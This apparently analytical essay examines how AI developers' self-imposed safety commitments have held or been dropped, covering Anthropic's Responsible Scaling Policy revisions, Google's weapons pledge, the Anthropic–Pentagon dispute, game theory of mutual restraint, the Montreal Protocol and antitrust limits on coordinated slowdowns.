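No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a broken safety promise on a developer's hiring, sales or funding. Anthropic's figures since it dropped its commitment in February 2026 show no obvious damage. Mowshowitz reports that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to net about $117 billion from its share sale, and that the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, above the offer price of $83.

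These totals could hide a real loss. If customers who cared about the promise had reduced revenue by 1 percent, the loss would have been about $170 million for the quarter, against an overall increase of more than $5 billion. Hiring totals could also hide a loss, because a few hundred researchers may matter more to safety than thousands of other employees, and people who never apply don't appear in the headcount.

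Anthropic and other developers could provide better evidence from their hiring records by comparing how many safety researchers turned down job offers in the months before and after a reversal. Pollsters could ask business customers whether a promise affected their choice of supplier, though Tomz's critics would warn against trusting answers to hypothetical questions. Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, economists can also check whether the price falls more than similar companies' share prices when Anthropic weakens a commitment. This test can't be applied to the February change, which came nine months before trading began.

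## Promises that developers make about themselves

A developer that promises to pause is its own judge and enforcer, and it can rewrite the promise whenever its board agrees.

Supporters and critics of such promises both compare them to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because the crew had wax in their ears and orders to ignore him. A developer's board, by contrast, can be tempted too, and is under no orders to refuse if the developer wants to break its promise.

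Timing makes the problem worse, because a promise to pause places almost no burden on a company until one of its models gets close to the threshold. Suppose the promise earns the company 3 units of goodwill a year. The company would lose 20 units by pausing, 12 by breaking the promise after reaching the threshold, and 6 by rewriting it beforehand. As the threshold approaches, the company loses least by rewriting the promise, and two years of goodwill are enough to offset that loss. The company could end up rewriting the promise even if no one lied when making it.

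### The 2023 promise and its escape clause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy paired levels of ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The policy left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its safeguards, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

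Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an escape clause from the beginning. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

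That change made a once unlikely exception likely to apply, because among half a dozen developers racing each other, at least one will probably have weaker safeguards than Anthropic's.

Anthropic also judged its own compliance. Its notes on the policy's versions (2026) list several shortfalls in the first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and in one area did not design the tests to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic concluded that none of this had created more than minimal risk. The next version relaxed rules the company had just failed to meet, doubling the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed margin. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, since rushing makes tests worse.

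### The safeguards of May 2025

The policy changed Anthropic's conduct at least once. In May 2025, the company could no longer rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, was able to help novices make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. These included programs called classifiers, which scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

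Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that teams with different priorities had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to run the same checks. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the RSP.

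This is the best evidence that a self-binding line can work, but it also shows the limits of one. Anthropic says it could put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost, so keeping the promise did not require a large sacrifice. Eight days before the activation, version 2.2 also narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend on theft by a few employees. Karnofsky writes that some staff had believed the standard did cover such insiders, and that meeting it would have been unrealistic in the time available. If those staff were right, Anthropic avoided a delay by changing the rule.

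### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Less than a year earlier, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. Protection against theft by hackers working for the best-resourced states moved to the industry column, as did the duty to make a strong argument that a model is safe.

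Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but such ambiguous evidence persuaded few people. It also said that no company acting alone could reach the highest security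 level Anthropic might need.

Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The company kept several commitments that do not depend on its rivals:

- It will maintain ASL-3 protections, or better ones, against chemical and biological weapons.
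- It will report on whether its models could sabotage important work, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them.
- Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, it will pursue security and monitoring goals, such as keeping central records of all critical development work.
- It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.
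- It will let staff report violations anonymously, and will not use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns.

Only the first of these directly restricts what Anthropic may release, and Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet that commitment.

Anthropic also promised to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it clearly has the lead, and the delay would last only as long as the lead did. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. If Anthropic and two competitors were equally advanced and one competitor was careless, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no lead and the careless competitor could not show that it had contained the risk. The new policy leaves this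 case to Anthropic's discretion, even though it is where a commitment to pause would matter most.

### The later versions

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on Williams and Freund.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
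|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commits to pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the escape clause; reaching an early level of autonomy now prompts more tests instead of stricter safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
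| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
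| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a Risk Report; lets it show the full report to 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Not all of these changes loosened the policy. Version 3.2 gave new powers to the Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board. But the company chose each change, and anyone relying on a particular sentence had to keep checking whether it was still there.

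### A broken promise or a corrected mistake

Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, had pushed for the rewrite for about a year. He says he wanted such policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core purpose, and points out that METR, the evaluation organisation he developed the idea with in 2023, had recommended an escape clause from the start.

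Karnofsky argues more broadly that people who write binding commitments have to predict the future, and in AI they usually predict it badly. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the company's models against state-backed hackers by then without pausing, possibly for years. He thinks pausing alone on ambiguous evidence would probably have looked like crying wolf. He accepts that stopping alone to raise the alarm might one day be Anthropic's best option, but does not want the company to commit to it in advance.

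Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the transparency. They add that a company that blames a lack of coordination should campaign harder for regulation.

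The critics mainly object to what Anthropic let people believe about its policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says the company's employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out of its commitments later. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another critic writes that people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied there that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

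Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once rebuked a sceptic by saying that the policy stated very clearly when the company would pause. He now says that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. His defence is accurate as far as it goes, but it also shows the weakness of the original policy, which was that the promise was fairly specific but nothing prevented the company from changing it.

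Habryka doesn't think Anthropic should have kept its old policy, which he calls unworkable and says the company should never have published. But he says people should still hold Anthropic accountable for breaking it. Mowshowitz agrees, and gives the company credit for announcing the change before it reached the thresholds. That seems the fairest reading, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, but it gained recruits and trust from people who thought it would not use that right to remove the central commitment.

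### Restraint without a commitment

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. This fits the argument that a company reports more candidly when a declaration has milder consequences for it. But Anthropic made the statement in a share prospectus, where it could face lawsuits for leaving out something important, so the new policy may not explain its candor.

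Then, on 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause of its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

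Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. People can disagree about whether six weeks is an extended period, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway.

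The pause shows that a developer can hold back without having promised to, though it can then also resume without breaking a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he hopes to formalise such steps over time, but two days after his essay Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a promise to pause, but only Anthropic's leaders can tell whether its condition has been met.

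Anthropic's public safety goals provide a little more evidence on whether a promise has to be binding. The company aimed to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as using outside bug hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026. The goal was explicitly non-binding, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met it. Meeting the goal also helped the business, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would meet a goal that required it to stop.

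### What rivals' behaviour allows OpenAI and Google to do

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "high" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

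The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It sets "critical capability levels" and recommends protections for each. But the company says these protections benefit society much less if other developers lack them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether the rest of the field does. DeepMind therefore presented safeguards as industry recommendations before Anthropic did.

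| Policy | When the developer may relax | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor | Consult government authorities and, as far as possible, make its case in public |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and lobby for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, show that overall risk barely rises, announce the change, and stay safer than the rival |
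| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The field does not adopt similar protections | Left open |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Needs no clause, because the stricter safeguards are only recommendations | Explain its reasoning in a Risk Report |

OpenAI's clause is the best designed of these because it sets a minimum standard for safeguards as well as requiring an announcement. But that minimum depends on the worst rival's safeguards. If a careless developer releases a dangerous model with no protection, OpenAI could remove most of its own safeguards and still be safer. The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but OpenAI itself would assess whether the condition is met, and each unsafe model already on the market makes it easier to argue that one more hardly matters.

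An escape clause of this kind also has a legitimate purpose. A promise to pause whatever happens is hard to believe when everyone can see how much the developer would lose by keeping it, so a promise with an exception may be more credible. More of the original promise survives when the exception is narrower and its use is more visible.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made a promise about use rather than capability, and also dropped it. In June 2018, after staff protested its drone contract, it said it would not pursue four applications of AI: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons designed to injure people, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights. The pledge had some force at first. A few months later, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion,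 partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole list from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google would now rely on human oversight and weighing benefits against risks. Five months later, it won a Pentagon contract for AI worth up to $200 million.

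Google's list had no end date, escape clause or procedure for changing it. Google did not need anyone outside the company to agree before removing it. By the time it did so, OpenAI and Meta had also opened their models to military work, so Google did not stand out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic won a Pentagon contract of the same size in the same month, July 2025. Its terms of use did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use, which conflicted with Anthropic's two limits.

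Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, and gave him until the evening of the 27th to drop them. If he refused, the department would end the contract and either use a Cold War law to compel Anthropic's cooperation or declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.

The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude in either way, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a supplier decide what the armed forces could do within the law. This is a serious argument, because an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for its use of force. Amodei replied on the 26th that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree. He thought the law had not caught up with what AI could do with commercially available data about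 citizens, and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons by themselves. The second objection allows Anthropic to change its mind if the models improve.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said it had the same two limits, but it accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law and technical safeguards to enforce them. After criticism, it added more explicit language on domestic surveillance.

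Anthropic sued in two courts in March. Its executives said that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars in revenue that year. The first rulings went in opposite directions:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of its right to free speech.
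- On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm but gave more weight to the government's control over military supplies in wartime.

Together, these rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies. The company had not given up either limit. The wider damage to its business seems to have been smaller than its executives feared, since its revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter.

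### Why one line held and the other did not

The evidence that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment because of Hegseth's ultimatum is weak, though some people suspected a connection because both happened on the same day. Karnofsky had been working on the change for about a year, and the Pentagon's demand was about how it could use Claude, not when Anthropic would train the next model.

Anthropic says it dropped the pause because of competition, but that can't be the whole explanation. It refused the Pentagon even though rivals were ready to take the business, and one did so the same night. Anthropic could refuse a customer and still have a leading model, but not if it paused for years. Its leaders believe that its influence over the rest of the industry depends on staying near the front.

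The financial evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion at the time. But the company knew about the threatened designation before it refused, and it could not know that a judge would block part of it. It kept its limits on use despite the risk of losing billions.

Google's pledge was a limit on use, and the company gave it up without facing an ultimatum. The three cases therefore don't show that limits on use are sturdier than limits on development.

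| | Anthropic's pause commitment | Google's weapons pledge | Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the change | People inside the company | The company's leaders | A customer |
| What keeping it required | Halting its main work if safeguards fell behind | Turning down a class of contracts | Saying no to one customer |
| How the question arose | In a policy review | In a policy review | In a public ultimatum with a deadline |
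| Result | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

Each company dropped a limit when its own leaders wanted to and could choose the moment. Anthropic kept its limits when an outsider publicly demanded that it give them up. Keeping them also required no difficult measurement and no change in its staff's daily work. Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence helps explain the difference, because it is easier to keep refusing something than to stop work already under way.

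The leaders' convictions matter as well. Karnofsky had argued against a unilateral slowdown in principle, while Amodei described the two uses as wrong or unsafe. This explanation fits the facts well, but it is hard to use for prediction because outsiders mostly learn what a company's leaders believe by watching what they do. The practical lesson Mowshowitz draws from the dispute is to put more hope in a company that takes a stand now than in one that says it will do so later.

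This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three cases, two of them from one company. But it suggests that a promise to pause is about the hardest kind for a developer to keep, since it applies later, depends on an ambiguous measurement and requires the company to stop its main work.

### Ways to bind more firmly

One remedy is to give someone else the right to enforce the promise. A developer could sign a contract under which it forfeits money if it trains a model past a threshold without the safeguards it has promised. Companies already make similar commitments about emissions. When the Italian energy company Enel missed its 2023 target, the interest rate on several of its bonds rose by a quarter of a percentage point, without anyone having to sue.

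The penalty would have to be much larger for AI. On $20 billion of bonds, a quarter-point rise in the interest rate would cost $50 million a year, less than the $77 million that the developer in an earlier example gained by skipping a safeguard for four weeks. A two-point rise would cost $400 million a year. Bondholders would also have a reason to insist on the penalty, because they would collect the extra interest, whereas shareholders who want faster growth might waive it.

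Ordinary liability law could add to the pressure on developers to keep their promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. A victim could cite a developer's abandoned promise as evidence of what the developer once thought reasonable. But this helps only after someone has been harmed, and it may encourage companies to promise less.

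Even when a developer's promise is a contract, someone has to judge whether the developer has kept it. Anthropic's current policy provides for outside experts to review some Risk Reports, and for an annual outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures. The experts can publish their disagreement, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the August 2026 report, discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. A stronger arrangement would let the outside judge decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and make the safeguards compulsory from that moment. The company has an incentive not to declare a crossing because it pays for the safeguards, and under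 this arrangement it would no longer make that decision.

The simplest device is to delay any loosening of the policy. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. If loosening had required six months' notice, while tightening still applied at once, the pause commitment would have stayed in force until late August 2026. Staff, customers and legislators would have had time to respond before they lost it. Sweden protects its constitution in a similar way, since parliament must pass an amendment twice with a general election in between.

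Karnofsky's objection has some force here, since six months is a long time in AI and a bad rule could do harm before it expired. An outside judge could have the power to shorten the delay when the company shows the old rule is making things less safe. Developers could also limit rigid promises to matters that are easy to predict. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending or staffing for safety goals, and a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

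A delay on amendments doesn't bind the board if the board can abolish it the same day, so the delay would also have to apply to changes in the amendment rule. A developer could write it into its certificate of incorporation, which normally takes a shareholder vote to change. At Anthropic, the founders control 50.1 percent of the vote in most such cases, so the certificate would also have to require the Trust's consent.

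## Lines between rivals: when each keeps the limit because the others do

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because its rivals would carry on without it. The obvious alternative is a mutual line, which each developer or government keeps as long as the others do.

Such lines can hold without a court or a treaty. In quiet sectors of the Western Front during the First World War, British and German soldiers often shelled the same empty ground at the same hour each day and let each other's rations through. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation* that these truces held because the same units faced each other for weeks, so a battalion that broke the truce could expect shells in return almost at once. They broke down when commanders ordered regular raids, which soldiers could not fake because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties.

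### The repeated game

Suppose two rivals each decide, in every period, whether to keep a limit or cross it. Each gets R if both keep it and P if both cross. If only one crosses, it gets T and the other gets the worst payoff. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. (These capitals are unrelated to the p and r in the earlier inequality.) If the rivals choose only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by crossing, whatever the other does, so both end up with P although both would prefer R.

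Repeating the choice gives each rival something to lose. Suppose each keeps the limit until it sees the other cross, and then crosses for good. Seeing a crossing takes k periods, so a cheat gets T for k periods and P ever after. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a rival gives to the next period compared with this one. Averaged over time with those weights, holding back is worth R and cheating is worth (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P. Restraint therefore lasts when

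δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3 and P = 1, the condition gives these results:

| T | k | Smallest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.95 |

A bigger prize makes slow detection much more damaging. If δ is 0.9, restraint survives a detection delay of six periods when the prize, T, is 5, but only one period when T is 20.

δ depends on both a rival's patience and how likely it thinks it is to still be competing in the next round. A chief executive who values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's, but sees a 30 percent chance that the company will have dropped out of the race by then, has a δ of only about 0.67.

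Retaliating forever is also dangerous when detection is unreliable. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, two rivals who never cheat have only a 60 percent chance of keeping their limit for ten years. They could instead retaliate for two periods and then return to the limit. When T is 5 and k is 1, this raises the required δ only from 0.50 to 0.62. When T is 20, though, retaliation has to last at least nine periods to cancel the gain from cheating, so rivals competing for a large prize can't be very forgiving.

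### A prize that ends the race

The calculation assumes that a cheat eventually faces retaliation, which may not happen if crossing first puts the cheat too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Suppose T is 5, k is 1, and a lone crosser has probability w of staying ahead for good and collecting 5 in every later period. Restraint then requires δ(1 − w) ≥ 0.5. If w is 0.3, δ has to be at least 0.71, and if w is 0.5 or more, no amount of patience is enough.

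A known end date causes similar trouble. If both rivals know which round is last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, because nothing they do there can affect the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Many people think AI is a race of this kind. According to Chatham House, the United States and China are competing mainly to build an AI that would give the winner an advantage its rivals could not match. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He may be wrong, since the leading developers have so far stayed within months of one another, but a government acts on what it believes about the race.

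### When crossing also hurts the crosser

The temptation shrinks if crossing might cause a disaster that also hits whoever crossed. Suppose each period of crossing costs the crosser an expected loss of x, whether or not its rival crosses too. Both T and P then fall by x, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R − x)/(T − P).

With T at 20 and k at 1, an x of 10 lowers the required δ from 0.89 to 0.37. Once x reaches 17, even a rival that ignores the future gains nothing by crossing the line alone.

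Two rivals who would both rather stop can still keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop. A government that expects its rival to cross the line may decide to compete, since it would face much of the danger either way. Because the rivals need reassurance more than threats, their problem is easier than the prisoner's dilemma, but it remains unsolved.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known mutual line that has held is the one protecting the ozone layer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to a treaty in Montreal that required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.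 Every UN member has since joined, and the world has stopped making and using nearly all the chemicals it lists.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules penalized countries that stayed outside it. Members could not buy the listed chemicals from non-members, and later could not sell to them or import products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. A country that met the limits without joining could gain an exemption. The penalty grew as more countries joined, because non-members lost a customer each time.

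Substitutes meant that producers had less to lose by limiting CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Once it expected to sell the replacements, it had good reason to want its competitors bound by the same limit.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987 because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund to cover those countries' added costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion.

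Finally, members can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without negotiating a new treaty. They try to agree unanimously, but if that fails, a qualified majority can bind everyone. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996.

This design deserves only part of the credit, because there was little temptation to cross the line. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined in. On those figures, the United States would gain from the cuts whatever other countries did.

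Cheating still happened under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, others traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The treaty survived the roughly six-year delay in detection because the extra emissions set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

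### Where the comparison with AI breaks

No country could have dominated the others by making more CFC refrigerants, but one might by breaking a limit on AI, and six years of undetected cheating could decide the race. Cheating may also be harder to detect with AI, because a new training method may leave no trace outside the company that found it, whereas CFCs accumulate in air that anyone can sample.

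AI developers have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes either. Customers don't mind which gas cools their refrigerators, but AI developers sell the ability that a capability limit would restrict. Narrow systems, such as those that only predict protein structures, could replace general ones for some purposes, but not for most of the uses companies now buy them for.

The trade rules transfer better. The Beijing scientists wanted market access to depend on an international audit of each country's AI regulations, and Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme in 2023. Members could also withhold advanced chips. These measures could work against a small country that tried to host unregulated developers, but they would work much less well against the United States or China, because other countries depend on the products they would have to refuse.

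An AI treaty would also have to change faster than the Montreal Protocol, whose members took almost three years to make their first adjustment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals in which members would lower the compute threshold as training became more efficient. One draft would have them meet at least once a year to do so, and some researchers favour a review every couple of months.

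### Slowdowns among companies

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a conditional pause for AI developers. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses related work and notifies the others, who pause too. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards. The developer that finds the danger then doesn't fall behind its rivals by reporting it, which removes one of the incentives that made Anthropic's old policy hard to keep.

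When rivals each keep a limit because the others do, they act much like a price-fixing cartel, which competition law exists largely to prevent. In both cases, a few competitors hold back together, watch one another and retaliate against any that cheat. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed a three-step slowdown. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Amodei called the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and in the repeated game they would shorten k.

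Amodei knew that the second step might be illegal. He wanted the US government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least permit them, with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably that day. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting.

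Six days after the essay appeared, four AI subscribers sued the four companies in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. They want triple damages and a court order ending the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite no leaked documents or secret meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

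The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies agreed, not just that they behaved similarly. A company may lawfully slow down because it expects its rivals to follow, and publicly praising an essay does not obviously create a contract. The plaintiffs' most useful evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But that work could have been about safety methods, which is very different from agreeing on a speed.

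If the companies agreed on a speed of development, they might break antitrust law even if their intentions were good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it led to unsafe buildings. The court held that a group of competitors cannot defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Judges have reason to be suspicious of such claims. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government case accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls through a joint research programme that was supposed to develop them.

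The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If that argument succeeds, a company that asks permission will be worse off than one that says nothing, and the next developer who doubts that a joint safety measure is legal will be less likely to say so.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer would not stop private citizens from suing. They can register joint research, which limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. They may also lobby together for a law.

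A broad exemption looks unlikely. Companies asked Congress and federal regulators for one that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat here is a barrier that keeps new competitors out. The accusation has some basis, since a joint slowdown would tend to keep the current leaders ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning when he proposed a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

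The administration preferred its nonbinding accord on internal oversight and audits, which six AI companies signed with Trump in late September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

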